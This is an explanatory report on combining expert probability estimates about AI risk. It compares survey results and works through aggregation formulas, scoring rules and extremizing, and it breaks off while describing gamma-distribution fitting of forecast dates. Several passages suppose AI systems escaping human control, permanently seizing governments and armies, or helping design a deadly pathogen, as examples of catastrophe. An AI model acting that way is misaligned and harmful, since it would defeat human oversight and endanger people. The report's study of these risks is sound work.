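# Combining expert judgements on AI risk: medians, weights and questions that cannot yet be checked

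## What experts are asked about AI risk, and how far apart they are

Expert judgement aggregation combines many people's answers to an uncertain question into one number or probability distribution, called the aggregate. Analysts use it where data are scarce, for instance to estimate how likely a dam is to fail or a volcano to erupt. In the study of AI risk, the questions include whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe, when AI systems will reach particular capabilities, and how hard it is to make such systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. Researchers have collected thousands of answers since 2016. Individual estimates of the chance of human extinction or something comparably bad range from below one in a million to above nine in ten.

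An official who must decide whether companies have to pass a safety test before releasing a new model might have a spreadsheet of expert answers to guide her. The simplest way to combine them is to take the median, the middle answer when they are sorted. She could instead take the mean, give more weight to people who have a good forecasting record or know the subject best, or discard answers based on weak evidence. These choices matter a lot. In one of the surveys below, switching from one group of respondents to another changes the estimate by a factor of about eight.

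In most fields, an analyst would defend such a choice by showing that it gave accurate results in the past. Few questions about AI risk have answers yet, so whether an analyst can do this depends on what the experts were asked to judge.

### Events with a date

Some questions name an event and a deadline. For example, experts in the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey that the Forecasting Research Institute began in 2025, estimated the chance that AI will solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars each. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that a quarter of the experts put the chance at about 81% or more and another quarter at about 30% or less. By 2040 at the latest the question will be resolved, meaning that its outcome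 will be known, and anyone will be able to see which quarter was closer.

Whether an event counts towards a forecast can depend on the exact wording of the question. In LEAP's ninth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute asked respondents when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. The survey closed on 10 June 2026. Two days later, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended foreign nationals' access to two models made by the AI company Anthropic. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) explains that the directive did not count, though many people would call it a restriction, because Anthropic had already released the models and the criterion covers only the initial release.

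Once enough questions have resolved, an analyst can measure calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a probability of 20%, about a fifth of them happen. But a forecaster can be well calibrated without being very useful. For example, suppose ten out of a hundred possible events happen. Ana gives each event a probability of 10%, so she is perfectly calibrated, but her forecasts don't show which ten are more likely. Ben gives 50% to twenty of the events, including the ten that happen, and 0% to the other eighty. He is also perfectly calibrated, and his forecasts are much more useful because they correctly rule out eighty events.

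The Brier score tells them apart. It is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, averaged over the questions:

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(p_i - o_i)^2$$

Here $p_i$ is the stated probability for question $i$, and $o_i$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A lower score is better, and someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25. Ana's penalty is 0.81 for each of the ten events that happened and 0.01 for each of the other ninety, so she scores 0.09 on average. Ben's penalty is 0.25 on twenty questions and 0 on the rest, so he scores 0.05.

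### Probabilities of catastrophe

Scoring does little to show who is better at forecasting extinction. Suppose one forecaster puts the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38% and another puts it at 3%. If humanity survives, their Brier scores on that question will be about 0.00001 and 0.0009, a difference that a single poor forecast on an ordinary question would outweigh. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to calculate the scores. So the probabilities that follow, most of which come from three research projects, have no track record behind them on events of this kind.

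The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) is the oldest of these. AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has run it since 2016 among people who publish at leading AI venues. It had 352 respondents in the first round, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the latest round. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes the questions in the first three rounds as nearly identical, so answers can be compared over time. The researchers often give random subsets of respondents different wordings of a question to see how much the wording affects the answers.

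The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. The institute brought together domain experts, whom it selected for their knowledge of a subject such as AI, nuclear weapons or biological risk, and superforecasters, who had outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Participants made forecasts, read one another's reasoning and argued, and they could earn money for persuading others. According to the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, few of them changed their minds.

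LEAP, from the same institute, surveys a panel of AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public in waves and compares the groups' answers. For many questions, respondents estimate how likely an event is if AI progresses slowly up to 2030, and again if it progresses rapidly.

The distinction between domain experts and superforecasters matters throughout this report because each group has limitations. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2025) concede in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that their respondents are experts in AI research but may lack general forecasting skill. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that resolved within about two years.

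The table below gives the headline estimates. It also includes a February 2026 survey of 59 people who work on AI safety and other existential risks, all attending a small summit for leaders of that field.

| Survey and respondents | When asked | Event | Median | Mean, where published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESPAI, AI researchers | October 2023 | AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment; no deadline | 5% | 16.2% |
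| ESPAI, AI researchers | December 2024 | Same event | 10% | 18.3% |
| Summit survey, 59 safety leaders | February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34.1% |
| LEAP Wave 9, AI experts | May–June 2026 | AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100, *if AI progress is slow* | 2% | – |
| LEAP Wave 9, AI experts | May–June 2026 | Same event, *if AI progress is rapid* | 10% | – |
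| XPT, domain experts | June–October 2022 | Human extinction by 2100, from any cause | 6% | – |
| XPT, superforecasters | June–October 2022 | Same event | 1% | – |

This section takes the 2023 ESPAI figures and the exact wording of the question from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The figures for the December 2024 round come from the Hungarian news site Portfolio (2026). AI Impacts did not publish that round until September 2026, as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The answers were by then more than 18 months old, which is a long time in this field.

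The figures in the median column are for different events, so they do not show eight years of opinion, or even four, on one risk. ESPAI's event includes permanent disempowerment, while LEAP's requires deaths. If AI systems permanently took control of every government and army but nobody died, ESPAI's event would have happened and LEAP's would not. If an AI system released an engineered virus that killed a billion people, and the survivors then rebuilt, that would meet LEAP's definition but not ESPAI's. Neither event contains the other, so a consistent expert could give either one the higher probability. It is a coincidence that the median was 10% for both ESPAI in 2024 and LEAP's rapid scenario.

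Two of the surveys in the table also ask about risk from any cause. In the XPT, the superforecasters' median for extinction was 0.38% from AI alone and 1% from all causes. The domain experts' figure for AI was about 3%, which is the factor of eight mentioned above. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026), a piece in an Australian trade magazine, gives "near 3 per cent" as the tournament's estimate and leaves out the superforecasters, so its readers would not know that the tournament produced two different figures.

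Another problem with the summit survey is that its respondents disagreed about what disempowerment means. One would not count a future in which human preferences, on reflection, still have a major influence, even if humans as they exist today are gone. Another put the chance of extinction below 10% and thought most of the risk was disempowerment, but doubted that disempowerment would necessarily make the future bad. With only 59 answers, a few such readings could noticeably shift the result.

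#### What the LEAP forecasts depend on

LEAP's slow scenario describes a world in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans across cognitive and physical tasks by 2030. The median expert's probability of a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity was as follows:

| | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow AI progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
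| Rapid AI progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The institute summarises the difference as a roughly fivefold increase. That fits the figures for 2050 and 2100. The ratio for 2030 is more than twelve, but the numbers there are very small.

To get one figure from this table, the official needs a probability for each scenario. If she treats the medians as one person's beliefs, ignores scenarios between slow and rapid progress, and considers those two equally likely, she gets 6% by 2100. If she instead gives rapid progress a 10% chance, she gets 2.8%. Some of the disagreement about risk is therefore disagreement about the speed of progress, and a survey that does not ask about them separately cannot show how much.

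The experts also estimated the risk of a catastrophe of the same size from any cause. With rapid progress, the median was 15% by 2100, compared with 10% for AI. The institute calculated AI's share of the total risk for each respondent, and the median share was about 67% in the rapid scenario and roughly 30% in the slow one. Those who gave AI a high share argued that it is becoming involved in every route to catastrophe, so a disaster without it is hard to picture. Those who gave it a low share considered the other routes substantial risks in their own right. The disagreement is at least partly about classification, since deaths from a pathogen that a state designed using AI could be counted under either AI or biological weapons.

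Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that faster progress raises the risk because society has less time to adapt. Their more substantive dispute was about scale, and whether a disaster would ever kill a tenth of humanity. Some expected smaller disasters to come first and push governments to adopt protective rules.

#### How much the threshold matters

The word "catastrophe" covers a wide range of harms. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously over several rounds and see their peers' reasoning between rounds. In this study, a catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy. According to IDM, the 272 participants judged 18 of the 24 risk categories they considered more than 10% likely to cause a catastrophe by 2030.

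By contrast, LEAP's median experts gave catastrophe by 2030 a probability between 0.08% and 1%. It would be accurate to report either that experts put the risk of an AI catastrophe within a few years above 10% or that they put it at 1% or less, because the thresholds differ. The first includes a very expensive cyberattack, while the second requires more than 800 million deaths. LEAP's own respondents gave high probabilities when the threshold was low. The median expert gave a 62% chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median superforecaster gave 70%, and members of the public gave 35%. On this question the superforecasters gave a higher probability than the experts, the reverse of the XPT pattern on extinction.

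#### Disagreement within each group

Differences in wording cannot explain the whole spread, because people who answer the same question disagree as well. ESPAI's researchers in December 2024 saw one of three versions of the extinction question. Over all 1,489 answers, Portfolio reports, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The 59 safety leaders ranged from 5% to 95%, with the middle half of them between 14% and 50%. The widest spread is in the XPT. By one commentator's calculation from its published data, which leaves out seven people who answered exactly zero, the 5th percentile of answers on extinction from AI by 2100 was about one in a million and the 95th percentile was 37%. (That calculation pools domain experts and superforecasters.)

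Estimates from well-known people at AI companies are no closer together. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compares the chance of human extinction to a coin toss. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts it at 10% or more, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*, a Czech report on a series of interviews. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at Anthropic, gave more than 10% within the next decade, as Klainerman (2026) notes in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*. In these accounts, only Hubinger's estimate has a time limit, and a 10% risk over ten years is much more alarming than the same risk over all time.

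In the 2023 round of ESPAI, Grace and colleagues found that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from machines that outperform humans at every task were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance, so a researcher's overall attitude to AI is a poor guide to the probability she gives such outcomes. In the XPT, participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This suggests that some of the disagreement has little to do with AI and may reflect how fragile people think civilisation is, or what they mean by "1%".

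### Judgements with no agreed test

The last kind of question has neither a deadline nor an event. The main example is alignment tractability, which is how feasible it is, with given time and effort, to make advanced AI systems reliably pursue what their developers intend. AI Impacts has asked researchers how hard this problem is compared with other problems in AI. In the 2023 round, 57% rated it harder, including 21% who chose "much harder".

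This question has no resolution criterion, and it is hard to think of one. Suppose that by 2040 AI systems are very capable and do what their developers want. Two experts could agree on every observable fact, yet one could say that alignment turned out to be easy and the other that it was extremely hard and thousands of people solved it in time. The comparison with "other problems in AI" makes the question even harder to resolve, because each respondent chooses the other problems, and newer models may have solved some of them since she answered. The answer categories also have no units. "Much harder" could mean twice the work or a thousand times the work, so there is no obvious way to average the answers.

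In the December 2024 round, 46% of respondents thought that powerful AI with badly set goals deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, Portfolio reports. This figure measures concern, which can differ from how hard respondents think alignment is. Someone who thinks alignment is very hard may worry little because she expects no system to be powerful enough to do damage, while someone who thinks it is fairly easy may worry a great deal because she expects companies to skip the work.

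These judgements still affect the numbers in the table. An expert who expects powerful AI soon and thinks alignment is close to impossible is unlikely to put the probability of disaster at 1%, and one who thinks alignment is ordinary engineering is unlikely to put it at 50%. The official who has to decide which of them to trust on the probability of catastrophe is partly deciding who is right about alignment, and she has no forecasting score for either expert on that question.

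## The median, the mean and other rules that treat experts equally

The simplest aggregates treat every answer the same, whoever gave it. An official who uses one does not have to defend a ranking of experts, but she still has to choose a formula, and the common ones give very different results when experts disagree widely.

Suppose seven experts estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100, and their answers are 0.1%, 0.5%, 2%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 80%. Real surveys of AI risk do produce answers this far apart.

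### Four formulas and one panel

The panel's median is 5%. With an even number of answers there are two in the middle, and the median is halfway between them.

The linear pool is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities. If $p_i$ is the probability that expert $i$ gives, and all $n$ experts have equal weight, it is

$$\bar{p} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i$$

For the panel this comes to 18.2%.

A trimmed mean leaves out the $k$ lowest and the $k$ highest answers and averages the rest. If $p_{(1)}$ is the lowest answer, $p_{(2)}$ the next lowest and so on, it is

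$$\frac{1}{n-2k}\sum_{i=k+1}^{n-k} p_{(i)}$$

Leaving out one answer at each end gives 9.5%. Leaving out three at each end gives 5%, because only the median remains.

The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability into odds, the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. An answer of 80% becomes odds of 4, and 5% becomes about 0.053. The analyst multiplies the odds together, takes the $n$th root, and converts the result back into a probability:

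$$o_i = \frac{p_i}{1-p_i}, \qquad \bar{o} = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} o_i\right)^{1/n}, \qquad p = \frac{\bar{o}}{1+\bar{o}}$$

Averaging the logarithms of the odds is the same calculation. It gives 4.9% for the panel, which is close to the median, but the two can separate quickly when the answers change:

| Panel | Median | Mean | Trimmed mean (one from each end) | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
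| All seven answers | 5% | 18.2% | 9.5% | 4.9% |
| Without the 80% answer | 3.5% | 7.9% | 4.4% | 2.5% |
| Without the 0.1% answer | 7.5% | 21.3% | 11.8% | 9.1% |
| 80% changed to 99% | 5% | 20.9% | 9.5% | 7.6% |
| 0.1% changed to one in a million | 5% | 18.2% | 9.5% | 1.9% |

The mean depends mostly on the high answers. The 80% answer contributes 11.4 of the mean's 18.2 percentage points, more than the other six answers combined. An expert with a very low estimate can make it a thousand times smaller without visibly changing the mean.

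That same change cuts the geometric mean of odds by more than half, because this formula works with ratios. It is sensitive to extreme answers in both directions, and it is unusable if anyone answers 0%, because the product is then zero whatever the others answer. This is a problem for the XPT, which has seven answers of exactly zero. An analyst can replace each zero with a small number, but the choice of number is arbitrary. If the panel's lowest answer were zero, replacing it with one in a million would give 1.9%, while one in a billion would give 0.7%.

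The median depends only on how many answers fall on each side of it, not on how extreme they are. This also makes it hard to manipulate. Suppose the expert who believes 30% says 99% instead because she wants strict regulation. She raises the mean from 18.2% to 28.1% and the geometric mean of odds from 4.9% to 10.2%, but the median stays at 5%. *Fairness and Strategy-Proofness in Automated Market Makers* (2026) proves that any rule that treats experts alike, and shares some of the geometric mean's other attractive properties, sometimes rewards an expert for misreporting if she wants the aggregate to be close to her own view.

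### Medians that do not add up

A median can sensibly summarise the answers to one question but cause trouble when an analyst combines it with other medians. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reported a survey of AI researchers, conducted mostly in late 2019, in which 373 people divided their probability among five possible long-run effects of human-level machine intelligence on humanity. The medians were 20% for "extremely good", 27% for "on balance good", 16% for "more or less neutral", 10% for "on balance bad" and 2% for "extremely bad". These add up to only 75%, even though one of the five outcomes has to happen.

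This can happen even if every expert's answers add up to 100%. Suppose three experts each give 80% to a different one of three outcomes and 10% to each of the other two. The median for every outcome is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%. The means are 33.3% each and add up to 100%, as means of consistent answers always do. The geometric mean of odds gives 27% for each outcome, or 81% in total, if the analyst applies it to each outcome separately.

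To estimate the chance of a bad outcome, the official should therefore add each respondent's last two answers and take the median of the sums, rather than add Zhang and colleagues' last two medians and report 12%. She could also divide all five medians by 0.75 so that they add up to 100%, which would raise "extremely bad" from 2% to 2.7%. But this assumes that the missing 25% should be split among the outcomes in proportion to their medians, and there is no particular reason to believe that.

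Medians can also hide changes of opinion. ESPAI asks a nearly identical question, and Grace and colleagues found a median of 5% for "extremely bad" in 2016, 2022 and 2023. But between 2022 and 2023, the mean fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%.

### What each formula preserves

Statisticians and philosophers have tried to settle which formula to use by listing the properties a good one should have. The two that matter most here conflict with each other.

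A pooling rule satisfies marginalisation if an analyst gets the same result whether they combine outcomes before or after pooling. Suppose two experts each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 20%. One gives 19% to AI systems escaping human control and 1% to people misusing AI, and the other gives 1% and 19%. The mean for each route is 10%, so the total is 20%, which is what the analyst would get by averaging the experts' overall estimates.

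The logarithmic pool, which extends the geometric mean of odds to more than two outcomes, gives a different total. For each outcome, the analyst multiplies the $n$ experts' probabilities and takes the $n$th root, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. Each route now gets 4.9%, and the total is 9.8%, about half of what both experts believe. The lower total may be reasonable. If each expert has evidence that almost rules out a different route, then both routes are unlikely, but neither expert could tell that from their own evidence. In *Opinion Pooling* (2024), Elkin and Pettigrew make the more general point that experts with different private evidence can all favour a conclusion that their combined evidence refutes.

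Another reason not to insist on marginalisation comes from an example in *Some Problems for Convex Bayesians* (2013), which describes a man who asks two professors whether Richard Nixon lives in New Jersey or California, and whether Nixon is an extraterrestrial. If one of them takes the extraterrestrial theory seriously, the man would be wise to ignore her answer about New Jersey too. But a rule that preserves marginalisation and fixes its weights in advance can't use that information, because the pooled answer about New Jersey depends only on what each professor said about New Jersey.

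The other property is external Bayesianity, which a rule has if pooling before or after learning new evidence gives the same result. Suppose a laboratory publishes a result that all seven panellists consider four times as likely if AI is going to cause extinction as if it is not. By Bayes' rule, each of them should multiply their odds by four. The geometric mean of odds then rises from 4.9% to 17.2%, whether the experts update before the official pools their answers or she pools first and updates the aggregate. The mean rises to 31% if the experts update first, but to 47% if she pools first.

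Elkin and Pettigrew illustrate why this could matter with the board of a company whose product has injured people. If the board's liability depends on how likely it thought an injury was, the verdict should not depend on the order of the steps in the calculation.

A defender of the mean can explain the gap, though. The expert who said 80% had considered the laboratory's result more likely than the expert who said 0.1% had, so the result is also evidence that she is the better guide. Updating first gives 31% only if the official keeps the experts' weights equal. If the official instead reweights the experts in proportion to how likely each had considered the result, updating first also gives 47%.

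No formula has both marginalisation and external Bayesianity unless it copies one expert and ignores the rest. This follows from two results. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) cites a theorem that, with more than two outcomes, only a linear pool can preserve unanimous answers while making the probability of each event depend solely on the experts' probabilities for that event, which is essentially what marginalisation requires. Elkin and Pettigrew report a 1964 result by Albert Madansky that a linear pool is externally Bayesian only if one expert has all the weight.

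It is unclear how much this matters. Genest and Zidek (1986), in *Combining Probability Distributions*, surveyed the early work on pooling and were sceptical of such tests, as was the statistician Dennis Lindley. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) summarises their objection that an aggregate is not any single person's belief, so it need not behave as a single person's beliefs should. This seems right if the official only wants a summary of opinion. If she intends to act on the aggregate and revise it as evidence arrives, she is treating it as her own belief, and the objection is much weaker.

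Another way to choose a formula is by how its answer will be scored. Suppose the official plans to pick one of the seven experts at random and report that expert's answer. If she reports the mean instead, her expected Brier score improves by 0.073 whether or not the catastrophe happens, and no other answer guarantees as much in both cases. Under the logarithmic score, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability she gave to what happened, the geometric mean of odds gives the best guaranteed improvement, 0.26. *From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* proves a general version of this link between scoring rules and pools. If the event happens, the logarithmic score penalises a forecast of 0.01% far more than a forecast of 1%, while the Brier score penalises the two almost equally. An official who cares about that difference has a reason to prefer the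 geometric mean of odds.

### Extremizing

All the formulas above produce an aggregate between the lowest and highest answers, which is sometimes a mistake. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss a doctor who is 97% confident that a dose is right and learns that an equally qualified colleague is 96% confident. Averaging would make her slightly less confident, though the colleague's agreement should make her more confident.

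Extremizing is the usual remedy. The analyst pools the answers and then pushes the aggregate away from 50%, most often by raising the pooled odds to a power $a$ greater than 1:

$$\hat{o} = \bar{o}^{\,a}$$

Eric Neyman's thesis, *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), explains when this is justified. Two experts forecast whether a coin will come up heads. They know nothing about its bias, so they start at 1/2. Each then sees one flip come up heads and moves to 2/3. If they watched the same flip, they have the same evidence and the right aggregate is 2/3. If they watched different flips, the coin has come up heads twice and the right aggregate is 3/4. Every formula in the table gives 2/3 in both cases, because the formulas use only the experts' forecasts, which are the same in both.

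The right amount of extremizing therefore depends on how much the experts' evidence overlaps. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Ville Satopää and Lyle Ungar, 2015) similarly concludes that extremizing helps most when even the best-informed forecaster knows much less than the group as a whole. People who study AI risk tend to read the same papers and follow the same arguments, and the XPT's participants spent months reading one another's reasoning. This overlap suggests using a power close to 1.

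Baron, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme*, add a reason unrelated to private evidence. Probabilities cannot go below 0% or above 100%, so when the truth is near one end, random errors mostly push answers towards the middle. These errors shift the mean but largely leave the median unchanged, so the median needs less correction.

#### Away from what?

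For AI risk, a more serious difficulty is the starting point. Pushing an aggregate away from 50% makes sense if the experts would have said 50% before they looked at any evidence. Satopää and Ungar give the example of a region where it rains on 20% of days. A forecaster there who says 30% has seen signs of rain, so extremizing should raise her figure, even though it is below 50%. If $\ell_0$ is the logarithm of the odds at the starting point and $\bar{\ell}$ is the average of the experts' log odds, the corrected formula is

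$$\hat{\ell} = \ell_0 + a\,(\bar{\ell} - \ell_0)$$

With $a = 1.5$ and a starting point of 50%, extremizing lowers the panel's geometric mean from 4.9% to 1.2%. With a starting point of 1%, the same power raises it to 10.6%. The results differ by a factor of nine, and there is no record of past AI extinctions from which to calculate a starting point. Because the result depends on the starting point, *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) builds the prior probability into the aggregate. It also describes conditions under which an analyst should pull the aggregate towards the middle instead of extremizing.

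Extremizing also has a theoretical drawback. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that a logarithmic pool is externally Bayesian if its weights add up to 1. Extremizing makes them add up to $a$. If the panel's experts update on the laboratory's result and the official then pools with $a = 1.5$, the aggregate odds rise by a factor of eight instead of four, because she has treated the same evidence as if it were partly new in each expert's report.

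### How the formulas have performed

Satopää, Baron and colleagues (2014), in *Combining multiple probability predictions using a simple logit model*, used forecasts by more than 1,300 people on 69 geopolitical questions. The geometric mean of odds had a better Brier score than either the mean or the median, and extremizing it, by raising it to a power, did better still. The best power was somewhere in a wide range, from about 1.2 to 3.9, and the researchers knew the outcomes when they estimated it. In *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015), Satopää and others criticise averaging and then extremizing as ad hoc. They argue that analysts compute an average from a model that probably does not describe how people forecast, then correct the resulting bias with a power that explains little about its cause.

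There is a larger test from Metaculus, a website where volunteers forecast public events. One user compared the formulas on 847 resolved yes-or-no questions, first counting all forecasts equally and then giving more weight to recent ones. Lower scores are better:

| Formula | Brier score, equal weights | Logarithmic score, equal weights | Brier score, recent forecasts weighted more |
|---|---|---|---|
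| Mean | 0.138 | 0.438 | 0.122 |
| Median | 0.134 | 0.417 | 0.121 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.130 | 0.409 | 0.116 |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremized with $a = 2.5$ | 0.131 | 0.430 | 0.115 |

The geometric mean scored slightly better than the median, and the median slightly better than the mean. Weighting by recency improved the score of every formula more than switching formulas did. Even the mean, the worst of the four, scored better with recency weights than the best formula did without them.

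Extremizing with a power of 2.5 was too much, judging by the logarithmic score, which penalizes confident mistakes severely. When another user tried a power of 1.5 on more recent questions, it did better than no extremizing. This advantage probably would not continue, because extremizing corrects underconfidence, and by the site's own measure its forecasters were 22% underconfident before 2020 but only 4% afterwards. A power chosen to fit past questions will also look successful on those questions, unless the forecasts were already perfectly calibrated. When the first user chose the power from the previous 100 questions and applied it to the next ones, extremizing had almost no visible advantage on the last 200 or so questions.

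The same doubt applies to the geometric mean. It tends to produce more extreme aggregates than the arithmetic mean, so when forecasters are underconfident it would score better even if the reasoning behind it were no sounder. One comparison tried to remove this advantage by extremizing each formula's results by the amount that suited it best. The two then had identical Brier scores, and the geometric mean did better only on the logarithmic score.

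None of this helps the official much with extinction, because the formulas have mostly been tested on probabilities where the choice between them matters least. In a 1978 experiment by David Seaver, groups of four answered general-knowledge questions, and the mean and the geometric mean performed about equally well. This was probably because the individual answers lay between 5% and 95%, where the two formulas rarely differ much. The Metaculus comparison covered probabilities from 1% to 99%. Three of the answers that superforecasters favoured on extinction could differ by factors of ten and still all be below 1%.

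### The dispute over rare catastrophes

Suppose the official is considering a safety rule that is worth adopting only if the probability of extinction is above 10%. She would adopt it if she used the mean, but not if she used the median or the geometric mean.

The case for the mean is that it determines the expected loss. If she thinks one of the seven experts is right but has no idea which, each has a one-in-seven chance of being right, and the probability of extinction is the average of their answers. With eight billion people alive, this implies about 1.5 billion expected deaths, against 400 million if she uses the median. The median would still be 5% if the three most worried experts had said 6%, 7% and 8%, although the mean, and so the expected number of deaths, would be much lower.

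Alex Mennen defends the mean on similar grounds in *Average probabilities, not log odds*. If one expert says 1%, another says 10%, and a listener can't tell whom to trust, the geometric mean of odds gives 3.2% and the mean gives 5.5%. The gap grows when experts disagree more. If one surveyor puts the chance that a holiday flat collapses tonight at 50% and another puts it at one in ten trillion, the geometric mean of odds gives about one in three million, which would make the flat safer than most. The mean gives 25%, which is high enough that any sensible person would sleep elsewhere.

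The opposing argument is that an expert's answer is often a poor measurement rather than a serious candidate for the truth. The person who said 80% may have misread the question, or counted as extinction some futures that the official would not. Without that answer, the mean falls to 7.9% and the official rejects the rule. Using the mean would therefore let one person decide the policy, possibly the one who answered least carefully.

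A larger survey reduces the influence of any one answer, but not that of a careless minority whose share stays the same. Suppose 950 respondents say 1% and another 50 click at random between 0% and 100%. The mean will be about 3.5%, more than three times what every attentive respondent believes, while the median will still be 1%. The careless answers don't cancel out in the mean because they can be at most 1 percentage point too low but up to 99 points too high.

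Supporters of the geometric mean also argue that the mean wastes information at the low end. If an outsider gives a policy a 10% chance of passing, the mean is about 5% whether an insider who has seen the plans says one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, while the geometric mean of odds drops from 1% to 0.3%. However, this example depends on knowing who the insider is. Someone who knew that should give her more weight under any formula, so the example is a better argument for weighting experts than for taking geometric means.

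Much of the disagreement is about what the experts' numbers represent. If they come from rival accounts of the world, one of which is correct, the mean is right. If they are noisy estimates based on much the same evidence, a formula that limits the influence of bad estimates is better. Answers about AI risk are a mixture of both. For a decision like the official's, the mean has the stronger case if somebody can first question the people who gave the highest answers, because they can then remove careless answers and keep well-reasoned ones. The median gives a well-argued 80% no more influence than an 80% entered by mistake. In an anonymous survey where nobody can check the answers, relying on the mean alone would be unwise.

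#### "Dissolving AI risk"

"Dissolving AI risk", a 2022 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, shows how much can depend on the choice of average. It collected estimates for each step in an argument that AI systems will escape human control and cause a catastrophe, then combined them in many ways to produce thousands of synthetic forecasts. The risk was below 1% in a third of these forecasts and above 35% in about 8%. The essay's headline result was the geometric mean of odds, 1.6%, while the arithmetic mean of the same forecasts was 9.65%.

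The essay described the synthetic forecasts as worlds that humanity might turn out to live in, and critics objected that forecasts described this way should be combined with the arithmetic mean. Suppose a fair coin decides which of two machines you will play. One pays out 1% of the time and the other 49%. Your chance of winning is 25%, so if a win pays \$80 and a loss costs \$20, you should play, because you gain \$5 on average. Taking the geometric mean of the odds instead gives 9%, and you would wrongly decline the bet because it would appear to lose about \$11 on average.

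The author replied that his data were more like a collection of forecasts than a set of worlds with known chances, and that geometric means are a reasonable default for forecasts. One critic partly agreed and suggested, as a compromise, pooling different people's estimates of the same quantity geometrically, carrying the remaining uncertainty through the argument, and taking the arithmetic mean at the end to make decisions. This is sensible, but it requires the analyst to separate disagreement between people from uncertainty about the world, and the essay's synthetic forecasts mix the two.

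### Reporting the whole distribution

"Dissolving AI risk" treats the choice of average as a side issue. It compares acting on any single summary to buying trousers for the average number of legs, which is 1.97. It argues that if humanity probably faces either a very small risk or a very large one, it may be worth spending a lot to find out which, and that an average of 1.6% or 9.65% does not show this.

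The spread of expert estimates matters when a risk recurs. Suppose two experts disagree about the annual chance that an institution collapses, one saying 0.1% and the other 20%. An analyst who averages them and applies 10% every year will conclude that the institution has about a 0.5% chance of lasting fifty years. If one of the two experts is right, and each is equally likely to be, the chance is about 48%. The fixed average is too pessimistic because it ignores that each year of survival is evidence for the lower estimate.

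But for a single decision about a single event, a distribution over probabilities may add nothing. A 10% risk could be an even chance of 9.9% or 10.1%, an even chance of 1% or 19%, or a one-in-ten chance of 99.1% and otherwise 0.1%. All three imply the same expected loss. The best policy differs between them only if the official can learn which case she is in before acting, or if her policy works in some of the cases and not in others. So it helps to report, along with the numbers, what separates the high estimates from the low ones, such as the expected speed of AI progress.

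Elkin and Pettigrew consider the more radical option of making the group's opinion a range. If one person says 20% and another says 40%, the pooled opinion is everything from 20% to 40%. This avoids several of the conflicts between properties described above. For the panel, the range is 0.1% to 80%, which would not help an official with a 10% threshold decide whether the risk exceeds it.

A published survey is more useful if it reports the mean, the median, and the 10th, 25th, 75th and 90th percentiles, and releases the anonymous answers so that others can combine them with their own formula. In ESPAI's 2023 extinction question, the median was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. Readers need both figures to see that a minority of the researchers gave answers high enough to pull the mean to more than three times the median.

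## Forecasts of dates, and the effect of wording

Many questions about AI concern when something will happen. An expert who gives a single year doesn't show how unsure she is, so surveys usually ask for several points, such as the years by which she thinks an event has a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of having happened. The analyst then has to combine curves instead of single numbers, which can be done in more ways. In ESPAI, though, the wording of the question has changed the headline date much more than the method of combining the answers has.

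### Combining curves

AI Impacts asks when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution to each respondent's pairs. This is a common choice for waiting times, which cannot be negative but can be very long. Two numbers determine its form, a shape $k$ and a scale $\theta$:

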